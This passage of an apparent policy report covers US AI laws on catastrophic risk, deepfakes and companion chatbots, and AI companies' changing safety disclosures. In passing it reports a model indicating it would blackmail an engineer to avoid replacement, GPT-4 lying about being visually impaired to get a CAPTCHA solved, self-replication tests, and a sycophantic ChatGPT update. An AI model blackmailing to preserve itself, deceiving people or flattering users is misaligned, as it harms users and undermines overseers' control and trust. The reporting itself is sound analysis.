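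Yet SB 53, the weaker law, refers to loss of control more directly. The legislature's findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) name "loss of control" as a possible catastrophe, and the law lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one of three ways a catastrophe can occur. SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not include this. Lawmakers seem to have accepted the extinction framing's description of the problem more readily than the remedies its supporters wanted.

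The supporting evidence had changed as well. The 2024 analysis relied heavily on who had signed the warnings. The 2025 one still cites the extinction statement, but adds experiments, such as a test in which an Anthropic model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. (These analyses each deal with a single bill, unlike the general committee reports in which *Regulating AI* found no discussion of AI with its own goals.)

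### Election deepfakes and intimate images

Texas and California passed the first American laws against election deepfakes in 2019, before the fears about the 2024 elections, but those fears probably helped such laws spread. Five states had them at the end of 2023, and about 20 did by the November 2024 election. Most of these laws require a label on deceptive imitations of candidates or ban them shortly before a vote.

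Federal regulators responded even faster. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls that imitated Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls also covered AI-generated voices. The commission had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls in November 2023, so the New Hampshire calls probably sped up a decision it was already considering.

Free-speech law limits this remedy. In September 2024, Newsom signed a law that broadened California's ban on deceptive election content. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law within about two weeks.

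The main federal law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, covers intimate images rather than elections. It criminalizes publishing such images without the subject's consent, whether they are real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Its supporters cited teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them.

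The Act therefore fits the false-information framing poorly. A "made with AI" label would correct a voter's mistake about a fake speech, but it would hardly help a girl whose picture is circulating at school. The Act has more in common with the later laws on companion chatbots, which also addressed harm to young people and had broad support from both parties. Hallucination led to much less new legislation than deepfakes, perhaps because existing rules for lawyers, doctors and publishers already covered many of its consequences.

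### Discrimination and "woke AI"

Most laws on biased AI came from the older concern about decision-making software. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of hiring software. In May 2024, Colorado passed a broader law on AI used for important decisions about jobs, loans and housing, though legislators later postponed its start. In his order, Biden also promised not to tolerate AI that deepened discrimination. The racist output that users drew from early chatbots may have added to the general concern, but these rules did not depend on it or focus on it.

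Complaints about "woke" chatbots had a more direct effect. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founding fathers and Vikings, a clear reference to Gemini's images. The order lets federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, with some exceptions.

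This order meets all four conditions unusually well. The complaint had spread since early 2023, the order repeats the complaint's vocabulary and best-known example, and Biden's order contained nothing similar. But the order applies only to what the government buys, and developers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing material such as their system prompts. Trump signed it 15 days after Grok's posts about Hitler, but the order does not mention them.

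### SB 243 and companion chatbots

State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 on 30 January 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla)*, quotes him as saying that a Florida teenager's death made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". It also quotes press reports about the teenager, Sewell Setzer, at length. The analysis cites an OpenAI system card, a document on a model's tests and risks, in which the company noted signs that some testers were forming a bond with GPT-4o.

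The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. General chatbots like ChatGPT probably count, since many people use them for company as well as work. Operators have the following duties under the final text, LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025):

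1. They must clearly disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled.
2. They must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Without a protocol, they may not offer the chatbot at all, and they must publish its details online.
3. If they know a user is a minor, they must say that the user is talking to AI. During long conversations, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
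4. They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
5. They must warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
6. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use, without identifying any users.

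A person injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

The first version of the bill had stronger rules against manipulation. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as gambling machines do, and to undergo regular outside audits. The final law contains neither requirement. Late amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games, and the bill lost some of its support as a result, according to the California Legislature.

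The California Legislature's September analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), still describes the bill as a response to "emotional manipulation risks", although by then most of the bill's duties concerned disclosure and suicide prevention. A suicide protocol is easier to check than a ban on encouraging use, because almost any pleasant answer might encourage someone to keep talking.

The law also requires no age checks, so its duties toward minors don't apply when a company doesn't know that a user is a minor. It doesn't include the parental controls or automatic cut-offs that the Raines asked for. On the day Newsom signed it, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots, because he feared it could amount to a complete ban for minors. As he had with frontier models, he accepted disclosure and reporting requirements but rejected broader restrictions.

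### Washington's response to the lawsuits

The Raine lawsuit came too late to inspire SB 243, but it prompted a rapid federal response. On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The orders do not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

Five days later, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified at a Senate hearing led by Hawley. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the senators that companion chatbots posed "unacceptable risks" to young people. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) supports this claim first with New York Times and NPR reports on the lawsuits, then with the organisation's own survey and tests. The newest press report, about Adam Raine, was three weeks old. In the tests of Meta's chatbot, only about one in five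 conversations about self-harm or suicide led to an appropriate crisis response.

On 28 October, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban companion chatbots for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and impose fines of up to $100,000 on those that let chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The same two senators had proposed licences for powerful models in 2023. Congress had passed neither plan by the end of 2025.

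The table shows the number of days from each lawsuit to the official response. The dates for SB 243 come from AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025).

| Official response | Date | Days after Garcia sued | Days after the Raines sued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padilla introduces SB 243 | 30 January 2025 | 100 | – |
| Federal Trade Commission opens its inquiry | 11 September 2025 | 324 | 16 |
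| Senate hearing | 16 September 2025 | 329 | 21 |
| Newsom signs SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | 356 | 48 |
| Senators introduce the GUARD Act | 28 October 2025 | 371 | 63 |

California enacted a law just under a year after the first lawsuit. New York was faster, passing a law in May 2025 that requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that a companion chatbot is not human. By comparison, SB 53 came 853 days after the extinction statement.

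The difference in speed is easy to exaggerate, because both California bills moved through the same legislative calendar. SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature and SB 243 took 256. Most of the extra time for catastrophic risk came before SB 53 was introduced, including the year lost to the veto. The comparison also depends on the starting point. If the count begins with the Belgian suicide reported in March 2023, emotional harm took more than two and a half years to reach California law. A named American victim and a lawsuit seem to have been decisive, though chatbots had also become far more popular by then.

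The votes suggest that SB 243, which addressed emotional harm, divided lawmakers less than SB 1047 had. The Assembly passed SB 243 59 to 1 and the Senate passed it 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). But the Senate had also passed SB 53 37 to 0 at an early stage, so lawmakers of both parties would support a bill about catastrophe if its requirements were light enough.

### Competitiveness and the fight over state laws

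Opponents of these measures framed the problem as the United States losing its lead in AI to China, blamed regulation, and proposed removing it. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed an order that made American "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy.

The international summits changed in the same direction. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, leaving out the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, which about 60 countries supported.

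In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. In the Senate, Republican Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety. The exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child-safety groups warned that companies would use this wording to challenge the laws the exemption was meant to protect.

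Blackburn abandoned the compromise on 30 June, saying that states must be able to protect children until Congress passed its own law. The Senate removed the ban the next day by 99 votes to 1. Child safety clearly contributed, since it was one of Blackburn's main reasons and the compromise failed largely over it. But she also wanted to protect musicians in Tennessee from AI imitations, and many governors and state attorneys general objected to losing their powers. Several of the 99 senators had supported the ban until it became clear that it would fail, so the lopsided vote did not reflect agreement about AI.

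The vote came eight weeks before the Raines sued, so their case played no part in it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked advisers to draft a federal law to override them. The order used the competitiveness framing, but it also said the federal law should not override state child-safety protections.

### Where the measures stood in late 2026

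SB 53 and SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, though companies' first annual reports under SB 243 are not due until after July 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* places SB 243 at the front of a wave of state bills.

The EU simplified its AI Act in July 2026 but kept the rules for general-purpose models. The same amendments clarified the EU AI Office's powers to enforce those rules and banned AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

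Catastrophic risk returned to federal policy as a cybersecurity issue. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), describes this framework as voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days and that Trump had postponed the signing amid concerns about overregulation.

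The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. On 12 June, the government went beyond requests when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis called the result a licensing system in practice, which is close to what Altman had proposed in 2023.

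In the 2026 midterm campaigns, candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Only children's use of chatbots belongs to one of the four framings. The newsletter Transformer judged in November that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027, but any AI bill they pass would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

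## How AI companies changed what they said about safety

In March 2023, OpenAI mentioned sycophancy in a footnote. By October 2025, it had tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance and had published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal intent each week. Companies mostly made such changes after a public failure or a lawsuit, though their own staff had often noticed the problems earlier.

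### What OpenAI's system cards covered

OpenAI publishes a system card describing the tests and risks of each major model, so the cards allow a fairer comparison over time than speeches and blog posts do. The cards still differ in scope. The GPT-4o card concentrates on the model's voice features, and the October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card covers a single update.

The system card attached to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed 12 risks, including hallucinations, disinformation, weapons and "overreliance". Overreliance mainly meant trusting wrong answers, but OpenAI also warned that people who depended on the model could lose skills, and it urged developers to consider how the model's tone or personality might affect users. It gave no score for any of these concerns. The list did not include sycophancy, and a footnote said only that models may repeat a user's preferred answer.

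The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for loss-of-control risks by checking whether it could copy itself and gather resources without help. It found that GPT-4 could not do so effectively. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

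OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also reported tests of persuasion. Articles and chatbots based on GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but they were more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons. Because of those three results, OpenAI rated the model "borderline medium" for persuasion, its highest rating in any of the four tracked categories. The voice version was less persuasive, and its conversations shifted opinions 65 percent as much as conversations with a person.

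The same card, published two months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, has a section on emotional reliance. Testers had told the model things like "This is our last day together". OpenAI said these remarks seemed harmless but deserved further study, and added that a model with a human-like voice and a memory could make people dependent. It had not measured how often this happened.

| Risk | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Addendum, October 2025 |
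| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Tested by an outside group | Tested: no success in 100 attempts at self-replication | Deception measured | Not covered |
| Persuasion | Testers' judgements | Measured | No longer a tracked category | Not covered |
| Sycophancy | Footnote | No test before release | Measured | Not covered |
| Emotional reliance | Dependence discussed under "overreliance" | Described from testers' remarks | Named as a research topic | Measured |

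Bias and false information appear in all three main cards, so newer concerns added to the older ones rather than replacing them. Emotional reliance was the last of these risks to get a score. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explained that emotional dependence was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. Rarity does make a risk harder to measure, but OpenAI had tested in 2023 for something even rarer, an AI that copies itself and escapes.

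The choice of testers may explain some of the difference. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that its way of recruiting outside experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. Self-replication is also easier to test for than attachment, because a model either copies itself or doesn't, while attachment develops over weeks.

The sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model, where lower is better. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic. Early tests with real users are better evidence, though OpenAI measured the results itself. In those tests, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones.

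### What each statement followed

The table lists what happened shortly before each main public statement and what changed besides the wording. The earlier events did not necessarily cause the statements.

| Date | Statement | What came before | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February to July 2023 | OpenAI on superintelligence | The founders' long-standing concern, then the spring's warnings | A new research team, but not the product |
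| March 2023 | Anthropic's "Core Views" | The company's own research | Wording only |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Pressure from the government | Promises of tests, reports and watermarks |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's election policy | Forecasts about the 2024 elections | Links to voting information, labels on images |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | An internal review | One test fewer before release |
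| April and May 2025 | OpenAI on the sycophantic update | Complaints from users and the press | Update withdrawn, new tests |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI on users in crisis | News reports and the Raine lawsuit | Plans, followed by parental controls |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI's user-distress figures | The lawsuit and the company's own research | A retrained default model |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI's ban for minors | Lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers | No open-ended chat for under-18s |
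| November 2025 | Anthropic on political even-handedness | The "woke AI" order and White House criticism | A published test |
| December 2025 | Anthropic on user wellbeing | Its own research, and lawsuits against other companies | Crisis banner, published test results |

### Superintelligence and the White House commitments

OpenAI's warnings about superintelligence began before the pause letter. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the company would act as if the risks were existential. In May, he and two co-founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also said that models below a high capability threshold should not need licences or audits.

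In July 2023, OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and created a research team to work on controlling it. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety* on 8 March 2023, also before the pause letter. It argued that nobody knew how to make very powerful AI reliably safe, and that the problem might prove easy, hard or impossible. If it proved impossible, Anthropic saw its job as gathering evidence of that and warning others. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude six days after publishing the essay, which hadn't announced a product change.

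On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models for dangers such as weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias, to publish reports on major new models, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. The text mentioned protecting children once, in a general list, and did not mention emotional dependence.

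It's hard to tell how much the commitments changed companies' safety reporting. OpenAI cited them as a reason for publishing the GPT-4o system card, but it had published the GPT-4 system card four months before making them. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, which left companies some room to decide which models counted. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

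### Election rules and the end of persuasion tests

OpenAI published its election policy on 15 January 2024, six days before the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, so it was responding to forecasts rather than to that incident. The policy barred people from using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning, to build chatbots that posed as candidates, or to discourage people from voting. If Americans asked how to vote, ChatGPT would direct them to an official website, and the company's image generator would refuse to depict real candidates.

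OpenAI had already restricted political campaigning in 2023, so some of these rules were not new. The company enforced them that same month by suspending the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. It later said that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the leading candidates in the month before the election. The count does not show how many of those users meant to deceive anyone.

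On 15 April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangers it tracks most closely. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks, originally covered hacking, weapons, persuasion and models that act autonomously. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

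The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks only dangers that could cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair. A chatbot that slowly shifts voters' opinions will rarely meet these conditions. One that contributes to a user's suicide will not meet them either, so the framework gave OpenAI no reason to test for emotional harm. OpenAI did say it would keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional wellbeing.

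Experts disagreed about the change. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were downgrading risks just as their models came close to posing them. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought usage rules were a reasonable solution because persuasion is vague and hard to test before release.

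The difficulty of testing persuasion is a weak reason for the change, since OpenAI had already run such tests with thousands of people. A better reason is that most kinds of persuasion don't belong in a framework for mass-casualty disasters. They would need a separate test with a lower threshold, and OpenAI soon had reason to want one.

### The sycophantic update

Nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

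OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts. On 29 April 2025, it said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison found this explanation thin and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all. He said several journalists had already contacted him about the story (Willison 2025). On 2 May, OpenAI gave a much fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

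During training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The older signals might score an honest answer higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings might favor the flattering one by a wider margin.

- If users' ratings count for 10 percent, the honest answer scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63.
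- If they count for 40 percent, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favours flattery.

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI gave the same explanation in words. It thought several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem for a similar reason. In a trial, users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to confirm it, and its safety checks focused mostly on malicious users. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

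OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let personality problems block a release. It also said that people had used ChatGPT less for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. But its staff had described emotional reliance in August 2024 and had contributed to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which analysed more than three million conversations and appeared weeks before the update. This work had not yet become part of the company's release process.

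### From the Raine lawsuit to the user-distress figures

OpenAI admitted some of ChatGPT's failures before Adam Raine's parents sued the company. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That day, it also began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. By then, several newspapers and magazines had described users who developed delusions.

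OpenAI said its goal was not to hold people's attention, but also that it tracked whether they came back each day, week or month. The Decoder reported that a leaked internal strategy paper from January 2025 listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. OpenAI also faced pressure from users. When it replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, so many of them complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

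On 26 August, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming the Raines, and said it had planned to wait until after its next major update to publish. It acknowledged that safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and announced plans for parental controls and easier access to emergency help.

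A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and said sensitive conversations would go to models that reason before answering. The controls arrived on 29 September. OpenAI had not mentioned them on 4 August, so the lawsuit probably sped them up, but its work on recognising distress had clearly begun before the suit. California had not yet passed SB 243, which doesn't require parental controls.

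OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated how many users showed signs of distress. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 percent would be about 1.2 million people.

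These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About one in 20 American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any product with this many users will have some in crisis. The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. In a group of a million users, 1,000 might show real signs of suicidal intent. If the software flags 900 of them and wrongly flags just 0.06 percent of everyone else, it will flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15 percent of the group, and about 600 of those flags will be wrong. The software could also miss people who hide their intentions.

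OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT's default model on 3 October with help from more than 170 clinicians, and estimated that bad answers had become 65 to 80 percent less common in these areas. The table combines results from that post and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Subject | Acceptable answers, August model (%) | Acceptable answers, October model (%) | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians (%) |
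| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reliance | 51 | 98 | 42 |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27 | 93 | 39 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77 | 91 | 52 |

The clinicians' ratings are probably the better guide. Software produced the scores for the August and October models, and OpenAI had built the newer tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. A model that failed on different cases would score higher on such a test even if it were no better on average. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, found a smaller improvement, and agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of answers. With the same update, the hallucination rate on a test of factual questions rose from 49 to 52 percent.

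Two weeks earlier, Altman had written that OpenAI made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and could now relax the restrictions in most cases because it had reduced the serious problems. Outsiders could not check this claim because OpenAI had not published the conversations or its grading software.

OpenAI kept using the new tests after the news coverage faded. With GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it made mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard checks before release. In 2026, OpenAI reported that giving its default model short summaries of earlier warning signs improved its safe responses by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm.

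### Character.AI and Anthropic

Character.AI made the most drastic product change. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November, and limit their chats to two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

Character.AI said the ban was a response to regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) pointed to growing pressure from lawmakers and a "raft of lawsuits". No law required the ban. SB 243, which Newsom had signed 16 days before the announcement, allows minors to use companion chatbots. But the day before the announcement, senators had introduced the GUARD Act, which would prohibit minors from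 using them.

Child-safety advocates praised Character.AI's age limit, but some observers doubted that the company could identify minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The limit also does not protect vulnerable adults.

Anthropic was not a defendant in the best-known suicide cases. In June 2025, it published an analysis of Claude conversations and found that 2.9 percent involved emotional support, advice or companionship. In December, it described a banner that directs users to crisis services and published test results for long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of them, compared with 56 percent for the older Opus 4.1. These results suggest that the product did change, although Anthropic designed the test itself.

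Anthropic's statement on political even-handedness came soon after pressure from the Trump administration. Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in July 2025, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, publicly attacked the company in October. On 13 November, Anthropic published a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints to measure how often a model gave both sides equally helpful answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 95 percent of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 percent and GPT-5 in 89 percent.

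Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the order can't have started that work, but it may explain when the company published the results. Claude itself did the grading. A model can also put equal effort into both sides without pleasing them equally, and Stray and colleagues found that Claude's default answers pleased liberals slightly more.

### Two readings of extinction talk

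Company heads who warn of extinction may believe their own warnings, or they may be advertising their products or seeking rules that hurt smaller rivals, as critics already suspected in 2023. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

A person can believe a warning and profit from it, so evidence that they benefit doesn't show whether they believe it. More useful evidence would be behaviour that differs depending on whether they believe the warning.

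| Evidence | If the warning is sincere | If it is marketing or lobbying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private messages | Leaders express the same fear in private | They dismiss it, or discuss it as a sales message |
| Costs | The company gives up money or time to reduce the risk | Its warnings cost it nothing |
| Rules | It supports strict rules that bind itself | It supports rules that burden rivals, and resists others |
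| Timing | Warnings follow worrying test results | Warnings follow fundraising and threats of regulation |

Private evidence suggests that the warnings were sincere, at least in the early years. Altman's remark about the greatest threat to humanity, which Blumenthal quoted at the 2023 Senate hearing, came from a public blog post of February 2015, before OpenAI existed. His email to Elon Musk that May, which a later lawsuit made public, shows that he privately feared AI but also wanted to beat Google to it. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first.

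OpenAI's willingness to make sacrifices for safety is less clear. It spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Forecasters it hired predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk of a dangerous race between companies, but it did not wait. It also never gave one of its research teams the computing power it had promised. Its 2025 framework lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones, though OpenAI must say so publicly and remain more cautious than the rival.

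OpenAI's record on regulation fits the lobbying explanation better. In 2022, it told EU officials that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves, as Time later reported. Altman supported licences for the most powerful models in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A sincere person could still object to a particular bill, or change his mind about licences as competition with China grew.

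Anthropic's record is more favourable but also mixed. It asked for amendments that weakened SB 1047, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the endorsement is hard to explain as a plan to burden small rivals. A cynic could answer that the law mostly requires what Anthropic already did.

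Timing could provide the most systematic evidence. A researcher could collect every warning by a company's leaders over several years, then compare the dates with those of funding rounds, hearings and internal test results. The test results would be hardest to obtain, because companies choose which ones to publish. Without them, the evidence supports different conclusions about different people, and is strongest for the view that Altman was sincerely worried before he had a product to sell.

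### Superintelligence in late 2026

AI companies kept discussing superintelligence, but by early 2025 their leaders often presented it as a goal. Altman wrote that January that OpenAI was turning its aim towards superintelligence and the "glorious future" it could bring. Warnings about superintelligence became prominent again in late 2026. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web.

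They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. The proposal would restrict both OpenAI and its competitors, so it fits either reading of OpenAI's motives until there is an agreement that requires OpenAI to give something up.
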